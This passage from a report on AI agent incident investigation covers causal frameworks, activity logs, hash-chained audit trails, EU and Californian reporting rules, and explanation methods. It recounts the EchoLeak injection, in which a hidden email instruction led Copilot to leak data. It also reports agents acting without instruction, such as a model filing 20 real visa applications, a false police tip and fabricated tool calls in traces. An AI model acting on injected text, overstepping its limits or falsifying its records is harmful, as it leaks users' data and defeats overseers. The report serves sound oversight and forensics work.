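This approach comes from the study of human error. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, failures of supervision, and the influence of the organisation. An investigator who finds that a pilot misread an instrument therefore also has to ask about the cockpit lighting, the roster and the airline's training.

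Ezell and colleagues likewise treat an agent incident as the end of a chain in which system and contextual factors lead the agent to make a cognitive error, and that error leads to the harm.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | In May 2025 a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations |
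| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | A support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks the customer's order history |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to write it again |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four cognitive errors with an agent adding payments to a website. The agent fails in observation if it overlooks existing code, and in understanding if it does not realise that subscribers have to be billed every month. It makes a bad decision if it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available. It fails in execution if it chooses the right plan but leaves out the error handling.

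Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws visible in an agent's output, without assuming that agents think like people. Such labels help investigators form hypotheses and spot similar failures across incidents. But "the agent misunderstood" can end an inquiry too early, as "pilot error" once did, unless the investigator also asks what made the misunderstanding likely.

Ezell and colleagues' framework has no separate category for supervision or management, which make up two of the four levels in HFACS. OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June, and the company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Neither decision was a property of the agent, its task or its tools. Ezell and colleagues say their list of causes is incomplete, and an investigator who uses it should add the decisions of the people in charge.

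### Which records test which cause

The framework divides the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Each kind contains material that belongs in an incident report and more sensitive material that companies should keep and give to investigators on request.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of each model and scaffolding component, with times and session identifiers |
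| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation details, change logs, scaffolding code, access to the model itself |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | The calls the agent made, the data it got back, how it gained access, errors, the tool's state before and after |

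Tool information mainly helps investigators check contextual factors, and system documentation mainly helps them check system factors. A change log, for example, can show whether a problem began with an update. Activity logs contain evidence about different kinds of cause. The system prompt and the scaffolding's own logs help with system factors, while the user's request and the web pages the agent read help with contextual factors. The model's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps can help with all three kinds of cause.

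Ezell and colleagues' mapping is slightly too simple. It links the user's request only to contextual factors, but an investigator can't establish that an agent misread a request without reading the request. For the agent that emailed a customer's records to a stranger, an investigator would need to compare the request, the web page and the agent's reasoning. The scaffolding's log would show whether a filter had checked the page and what result it returned.

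### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. The security team Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot leak confidential data, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after Aim Labs reported it.

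Nobody disputes that sequence of events, but the public advisories left the causes only partly explained.

| Kind of cause | What the advisories established | What they left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding let the instructions in and the data out | How its filters worked and why they failed |
| Contextual factors | An outsider could place text in an inbox that Copilot read | Which wordings would trigger the failure |
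| Cognitive errors | Copilot acted on the hidden instructions | Whether it took them for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway |

A later account, *EchoLeak* (2025), names some of Copilot's defences: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links, and browser rules about which sites could supply content. This narrows the search, but only the classifier's log could show how it scored the attacker's email.

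The repair depends on how the model interpreted the hidden text, which has not been established. If the model mistook the text for its user's words, Microsoft could mark text from outsiders more clearly. If the model recognised that the text came from an outsider and obeyed it anyway, clearer marking would achieve little, and Microsoft would have to change the model's training or block the leak outside the model.

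Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change logs for the defences and the patch. With these records, an outsider could judge whether Microsoft had removed the cause or had only closed the route that Aim Labs used.

### What a replay needs beyond the transcript

To use a replay as evidence of causation, an investigator needs other records besides a readable transcript. The most important is the exact input to the model at each step, which can differ from the conversation on the user's screen.

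A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run grows too long, the scaffolding removes older messages or replaces them with a summary. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start never to delete accounts with unpaid invoices. Later, the scaffolding summarises the conversation and omits that instruction, and the agent deletes such an account. Anyone reading the transcript would conclude that the agent had ignored the instruction. A replay built from the transcript would include the instruction, the agent would probably obey it, and the investigator might attribute the original deletion to chance. Neither method would reveal that the summary caused the deletion.

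The scaffolding can log every input in full by storing each message and summary once, then recording which ones each call to the model sent and in what order. This saves space because each call repeats most of the previous one. If a run has 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the inputs add up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, which is about 40 megabytes. Only 200,000 of those tokens are new, so storing them once takes about 1 megabyte, including the record of what each call sent.

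Some metadata can help even without the text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists timestamps, token usage and error codes among the things a log can hold. A sudden drop in input tokens between two calls would suggest that the scaffolding had cut or summarised part of the input.

A replay also depends on these details:

- **Versions.** The investigator needs the exact model, system prompt, scaffolding code and tool descriptions. A product name alone does not identify them.
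- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed. Even with the same seed the output may vary, since servers process requests in changing batches and this alters the rounding of numbers.
- **Tool state.** Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, whose contents someone would have to record before, during and after the agent used it. Screenshots can miss part of the state, such as whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

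Software for keeping these records together is beginning to appear. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that captures a complete agent session in a sealed "capsule" for later replay. Such software cannot preserve a model that its developer has stopped running, so a duty to keep logs should come with a duty to keep the model available for a time.

### Tamper-evident logs

A company under investigation usually holds the log itself, so outsiders will want assurance that nobody has edited it. The standard technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

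hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 5, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

A company that controls the whole log could hide an edit by recomputing every fingerprint from that point on. But the edit would be detectable if the company had already given a recent fingerprint to someone else. NovaFabric obtains a timestamp from an outside service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes publishing fingerprints on a blockchain while keeping the sensitive records private, and warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator alone controls an append-only log.

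Even an intact chain covers only the entries written to the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. In one version of the case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the chain would be intact in each case.

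Zhao proves a general form of this result. If an investigator has only records written by the company under audit, those records would be exactly the same if the agent had also done something forbidden that the company never logged. The investigator therefore cannot use them to confirm that every action followed the rules. But one authenticated action and a complete list of approvals are enough to prove a violation.

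In an experiment Zhao cites, a hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. A hash chain would also have failed to expose the fake tool calls in the Hugging Face traces, because it would have preserved them along with the real commands. Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper, such as a mail gateway or a bank, for every important kind of action and routinely comparing the two records.

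The contents of each entry also matter. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, says that agents' audit records must be tamper-evident. According to Zhao, the draft's seven minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet that minimum without showing that the agent had emailed a stranger.

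### What the reporting schemes require

The EU has the most demanding scheme for finding the causes of incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, commits its signatories to report serious incidents. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

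A signatory must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the signatory's response, but it can leave out the root cause. The signatory must add a root cause analysis when it can, in updates at least every four weeks, and must include one in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that contributed to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

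Separating the two stages is sensible, since a company that had to name a cause within two days would mostly be guessing. Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but the reporting commitment is weak on evidence because it does not list the logs they should keep beforehand. If information is missing, they record that it is missing. A model's developer may also never have had the deployer's scaffolding logs or a record of the state of the tools.

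The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. They consider it unclear whether the AI Act required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act did require one but may not require reports of future incidents.

California's SB 53 requires much less. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of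 a model. Later amendments are optional. The report does not have to include a root cause or any logs.

Few incidents will be reported even on this form. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta report that laws taking effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 cut the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

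The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a template for reporting AI incidents that governments can adapt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident.

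The reporter describes the link to the incident by choosing from labels such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Choosing one requires a causal finding, but the reporter may not have investigated anything. After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon could have chosen "human error" while the newspaper's sources chose "direct cause", and a reader of the database would have had no evidence for deciding between them. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that countries may want more information about causes from people with privileged access.

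The template suits a different purpose: anyone can complete it, which makes it useful for counting incidents by country and industry. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the policy goal as one of seven dimensions in designing a reporting system. The template becomes a problem only if people treat its counts of causes as findings.

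### The agent-specific guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents and says they may also apply to deployers. One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. The logs and reconstruction provide the evidence needed to find the cause.

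The guidance centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026.

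An action directed by an attacker does not count as uninstructed, so EchoLeak would fall outside the definition. This exclusion could be hard to apply, because a company whose agent had emailed records to a stranger would need at least part of the causal analysis to tell whether an attacker had directed the action. A safer rule would be to preserve the same evidence in both cases and classify the incident later.

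| Scheme | Status | Root cause | Evidence for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Binding only as a commitment by signatories | Required by the final report | Five-year retention of what the company gathers; no list of logs to keep in advance |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not required | Not required |
| OECD framework | Voluntary template | A label chosen by the reporter | Supporting material required; version and steps to reproduce optional |
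| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | Preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs recommended |

Other governments may go further. Fischer and Presta report that after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines that would include agentic cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). GovAI wants laws to specify which data frontier developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents.

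Rules for frontier developers would still leave out many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that people can run openly available models themselves, and that University of Toronto researchers have shown such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When somebody runs an agent on their own machine, no developer holds its trace, so the best evidence may come from the websites, banks and networks that the agent contacted.

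### Privacy, deletion and cost

A complete activity log can contain a user's medical questions, passwords and private correspondence, along with the emails of people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Separating reports from retained data partly addresses the privacy concern, because most readers would see only a redacted version. People could still object that the company should not keep the full version at all.

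A tamper-evident log can allow deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts the contents of each entry and later clears them while leaving the entry itself in the chain. Outsiders can still verify that the entry existed and that nobody removed it. But they can no longer read its contents, so the log doesn't preserve evidence of why the agent acted.

How long to keep records is therefore the harder choice. In May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the company extends the default period if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest keeping records longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

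Thirty days is a short time to keep traces of agents whose mistakes can go unnoticed. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect it until late September. A company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had none left to investigate. Keeping them for six months would cover many such delays, but doing so for every chat would harm privacy. Limiting the longer period to runs in which an agent sent, bought, deleted or published something would protect most ordinary conversations.

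Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible and suggest strict eligibility conditions. The customer could keep its own log, but the log may lack the model's full reasoning, which some providers do not show customers. The provider could instead encrypt the reasoning, give the customer the encrypted copy and keep the key. An investigator with authority over both could then read the reasoning, but neither the provider nor the customer could read it alone.

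Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. If a company records a million runs a day at 1 megabyte each, keeps the records for 30 days and pays two cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $600 a month. Agents that use a browser are more expensive to record, because 100 half-megabyte screenshots add 50 megabytes per run and raise the bill to roughly $30,000 a month. That is still small for a company of that size, though securing the data and answering requests for it would cost more than storing it.

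Companies have better reason to worry about trade secrets, since a full investigation may require the scaffolding code or access to the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. This protects the secrets, but few people can then check the findings, and a regulator with access may lack the expertise to do so. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want partial public releases or regular reports on trends. California offers the public little of either. SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

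Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from reporting more than any of this. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and honest reporting. These would need limits, because if they protected the logs as well as the company's analysis, an injured person could lose the only evidence of what the agent did. The American rule for NTSB reports suggests a workable division, which would protect the company's conclusions but let courts admit the factual records.

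## What do the EU's logging and incident-reporting duties secure?

Courts can admit a company's factual records only if the company made and kept them. The EU AI Act will require companies to make and keep logs for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and policing, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe, such as medical devices. The logging duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

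### What the log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online copy of the logging rule, requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to log events that help identify when it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it. It must also be able to log events that help the provider, the company that markets the system under its name, monitor it after sale, and events that help the deployer, the party using the system, monitor its operation.

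Incident investigators will often want the events that Article 12 requires systems to log, but the article doesn't require a record of why the system produced a particular output. The provider chooses which events to log in advance, largely according to the risks it foresees, so unforeseen failures are the most likely to leave no useful record.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. These logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

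Suppose police stop a man because of a false match. An investigator could compare the recorded image with his face and ask the named reviewers why they confirmed the match. But the minimum list omits the similarity score, the threshold for declaring a match and the software version, so the log might not show whether the match was strong or marginal. If the system failed to recognise a wanted person, the list would not cover that person's image, because there was no match. This gap is probably deliberate, since keeping everybody's face to investigate such failures would create a far more intrusive database.

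Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

Six months is much longer than the 30 days Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025, but it is short compared with the time a legal claim can take. The new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Discrimination in hiring can also take longer than six months to notice, because a single unfair rejection looks much like any other rejection.

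Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs under their control. Suppose a recruitment company uses another company's language model to build an agent that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses that agent. The recruitment company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but the model's developer is neither. If only the developer's servers hold the model's full reasoning, neither retention duty covers it. The recruitment company would have to secure access to that record by contract.

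### Reconstructing a refused loan

Credit scoring is a fair test of these duties because it is high-risk and one decision is fairly simple to reconstruct. In the earlier example, where a system wrongly flags an applicant as unreliable, an investigator would want to know whether the system received wrong data, such as another person's debts, or handled correct data badly. The investigator could not tell which had happened from a log containing only a reference number, a time and a score.

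| To find out | The investigator would need | Nearest basis in Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data were wrong | Every value that reached the model | Monitoring after sale |
| Whether the model handled correct data badly | Those values, the score and the exact model version | Monitoring after sale, detecting modifications |
| Whether the lender relied on the flag | What the employee saw and did next | Monitoring by the deployer |
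| Whether correct data would have changed the result | A working copy of the same version | None, because a log does not preserve the system itself |

Article 12 does not expressly require a provider to log full inputs, internal states or enough data for a replay, so a provider that recorded less could defend its choice. A regulator could reasonably argue that the article implies most of this, particularly for credit decisions. It requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a provider can hardly monitor a scoring system's performance after sale without comparing inputs, scores and later repayments.

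The cost of storage would be a poor reason for not logging the inputs. If the model uses 200 values of 8 bytes each, the inputs take up 1.6 kilobytes for one application and 1.6 gigabytes for a million. Recording the model's internal states is less important for a system like this, because anyone with the inputs and the same version of the model can usually recompute them. An incomplete log would hinder an investigation of an AI agent more, because an agent's runs are harder to reproduce.

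### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. EN 18229-1, a European standard, refers to it and connects logging with Article 12. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard for this purpose, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Many providers will then probably log what the standard requires and little more.

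The European Committee for Standardization's (CEN) draft of EN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

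A system can satisfy both conditions and still cause harm. Uber's software in Tempe suppressed braking for one second because its designers had programmed it to. A log that confirmed the software version and the intended use would not have shown the changing labels that delayed the response to Herzberg.

Other parts of the draft are more useful to an investigator. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, which could cover an alarm that never sounded or a safeguard that never ran. If a foreseeable harm would be irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify and attribute the harm, which for some systems could be far longer than six months.

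ISO/IEC 24970 covers more of the engineering. Under the draft, which the European committee is adopting as CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, logs can include inputs, outputs, decisions, system snapshots and surrounding conditions. Providers would choose which events are relevant according to risk. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what they need to log until a system is running.

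The draft would also require providers to document and justify how they choose which events to log, how accurate their timestamps are, and what limits they have accepted because of storage or privacy. If a log turns out to lack something important, this documentation could show whether the provider had considered recording it, which is relevant to fault even when the technical cause cannot be determined.

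The information a log must contain seems to centre on errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists error codes and severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, recovery steps, timestamps and component identifiers. But an agent that misreads "clear out" and deletes a customer's accounts may never encounter an error. The draft's triggers for logging include user requests and their outcomes, so the log might contain the instruction and the deletion but omit the steps between them.

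Neither standard was final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment by national standards bodies. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN's catalogue gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for its version of ISO/IEC 24970. Those dates would leave providers about six months before the first logging duties apply.

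### Reporting and investigating an incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
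|---|---|
| Widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |

The provider has to file the report, but the reporting deadline can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and a caller dies after the system gives the call a low priority. If the service realises this on 1 March but tells the provider only on 8 March, the provider may have only three of its ten days left. The provider can file an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

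After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 does not expressly require a root cause analysis or set a deadline for completing the investigation, though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does both. Article 73 also does not require the provider to publish its report, so the caller's family might never see it.

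The most useful rule for establishing causes requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the ambulance example, the provider could not retrain the model without telling the authorities, to see whether the problem disappeared, and leave them with only the new version.

Article 73 allows the provider to make the change once it has told the authorities, without waiting for their approval. That is sensible when the next emergency call might also receive the wrong priority, but it doesn't guarantee that the old version will be kept. The rule also doesn't expressly cover a routine update outside the investigation, or a deployer that changes its settings. Because software is easy to copy, a provider could preserve the original version while repairing the live one. An express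 duty to preserve the original would be more useful to investigators than the notice rule.

Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Some injuries caused by high-risk systems do not have to be reported under Article 73. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own procedure for reporting injuries. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law.

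### Does Article 73 already apply?

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. For Annex III systems, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The recitals of *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

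The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 73, and its *Article 12* page gives the postponed dates for logging. The European Commission also gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting rules, but it did so in September 2025, before the amendment.

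Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law differently. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* states that incident reporting will start on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. The draft gives no reason for this reading, but there are two arguments for it in the text of the Act.

Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the provisions the EU postponed. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to say that any system is legally high-risk.

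The other, stronger argument comes from the treatment of older systems. The amended Article 111(2), on EUR-Lex, covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the new dates. With limited exceptions, "this Regulation" will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly on or after those dates. If a company launches a recruitment system in October 2026 and a serious incident follows in November, the company has no duty to report it, because the launch came before 2 December 2027 and no change after that date can have happened yet. The same reasoning covers nearly every Annex III system that could cause an incident before December 2027, because it would already have to be on the market or in use.

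Latvijas Banka is therefore probably right about the practical result, even though the regulation didn't change the date of Article 73. A court could still decide that Article 111(2) was meant to delay only the design and logging requirements. A provider that faces a serious incident in the meantime would be prudent to report it, since an unnecessary report takes little effort and the provider has to investigate anyway if it wants to repair its product.

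Article 111(2) could exempt some systems from the logging and reporting duties long after 2027. According to the recitals, once a company has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without new obligations. A scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting either duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private lenders and employers have no final deadline. For software that changes every few weeks, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant changes in design. A recital of the original Act equates these with substantial modifications, meaning changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended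 purpose. That test may be awkward to apply to older systems, many of which will never have had such an assessment.

### What can the AI Office demand?

The new regulation also strengthened the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 75, the office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first category leave critical infrastructure, AI in Annex I products, and certain uses in policing, finance and justice to other authorities. Providers of high-risk systems that the office supervises will send it their incident reports.

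Article 75a lets the office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations about them, and to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. Its officials may inspect premises, copy records and question staff, and the office may appoint independent experts. A company that defies a formal demand for information can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, or €5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

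These powers are closer to the NTSB's than any that METR and Redwood had when they examined the attack on Hugging Face. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that they have applied since 2 August 2026. So far, the office can use them to check only the duties that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

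The power to order an explanation does not ensure that the evidence for one exists. Article 75a does not define an explanation or set a standard of proof for one, so a company might offer a hypothesis like OpenAI's account of why GPT-4o became excessively flattering. The company is barred from giving incorrect or misleading information, but it can answer that it does not know, if that is true. A retention order also cannot recover traces that a company deleted before the office learned of the incident.

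The office also has a narrower purpose than a safety board. It investigates whether a company broke the Act, and a system can cause harm without any breach. It must publish its final decisions, even when it closes a case without finding a breach, but it has to give only the parties' names and the main content of each decision, so much of the evidence may stay confidential. Information it collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the Act, so injured people will usually have to get the evidence for their claims through the courts.

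### Cars and machines

Vehicles are outside most of this scheme. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections, and vehicle law is in Section B. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that AI systems under Section B are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 therefore do not directly bind the maker or operator of a robotaxi.

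The Act affects vehicles indirectly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future rules for vehicles and other products. The recital lists these requirements as Articles 8 to 15, which include the logging rule but not the six-month retention period or incident reporting. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it also has some freedom over how much of them to adopt. Until it acts, investigators will depend on the crash recorders and automation logs that vehicle law already requires.

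The EU was more demanding with machinery, which the new regulation moved into Section B in July. The Commission must adopt health and safety rules for machinery that reflect the logging requirement and Articles 19 and 73. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. If a warehouse robot with high-risk AI injures a worker after that date, its manufacturer should have to keep logs and report the incident. The AI Act would not impose equivalent duties on a robotaxi company if one of its vehicles injured someone on the street.

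### Are general-purpose agents high-risk?

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on whether its intended use falls within an Annex III area or it is a safety component of a regulated product, not on its ability to act without supervision. Latvijas Banka lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A system used in one of these areas can still be exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk.

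The new regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that approved testing bodies may be qualified to assess. Lawmakers evidently expected some agents to be high-risk, but the listing does not classify any agent as high-risk.

| Incident | Logging and reporting duties for a new system |
|---|---|
| A scoring system wrongly flags a loan applicant | Logging from December 2027; reporting if the error counts as a serious incident |
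| An agent unfairly rejects job applicants | Logging from December 2027; reporting if the rejections count as a serious incident |
| A coding agent deletes a cloud service's environment | Probably none under these articles |
| An office assistant emails a customer's records to a stranger | Probably none under these articles, though data protection law may require a report |

Most of the agent incidents described so far resemble the last two rows. An agent running an online shop or managing a company's files can cause a large loss without falling into an Annex III area. The code of practice may still cover serious incidents involving the most advanced models, depending on the harm, but many agents run on smaller models.

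A general-purpose agent can become high-risk if somebody gives it a new purpose. For example, an employer that uses an office assistant to screen job applicants may legally become the provider and take on the provider's logging and reporting duties. The amended Article 25 would then require the original developer to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. An investigator could use all of these to find out why the agent rejected an applicant.

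But the developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance, perhaps in a single sentence of its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then be responsible for investigating an agent whose model it cannot inspect. Article 25 also requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, which may give the employer some leverage. But an employer that ignored the developer's terms may have no such agreement when the incident happens.

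## Can explanation methods show why a system acted as it did?

An investigator who has the right model, its exact input and a complete log can establish what a system did without learning why. Some methods for finding out why estimate how much each input contributed to the output, while others trace the computation inside the model or search for the training examples behind a behaviour. If the system is a language model, investigators can also read the reasons it wrote down. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) that such techniques usually explain a model's behaviour in general settings. An incident investigator has to explain one past event from preserved evidence.

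### Cars that record labels and cars that may not

How much an investigator needs these methods depends on how engineers built the system. In a modular driving system like Uber's, separate software handles each stage, so the log can record an object's class and predicted path. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace the wrong predictions to written rules. It could not explain why the software classified the object as it did, but it knew that this was the unexplained step.

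An end-to-end neural driver uses one network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Between input and output, the network computes millions of unlabeled numbers called activations. If such a car hit a pedestrian, its log might contain the video and the commands but no record of whether the network had detected her. An investigator could not tell a failure to detect her from a failure to predict her path, and would have no written rule to consult.

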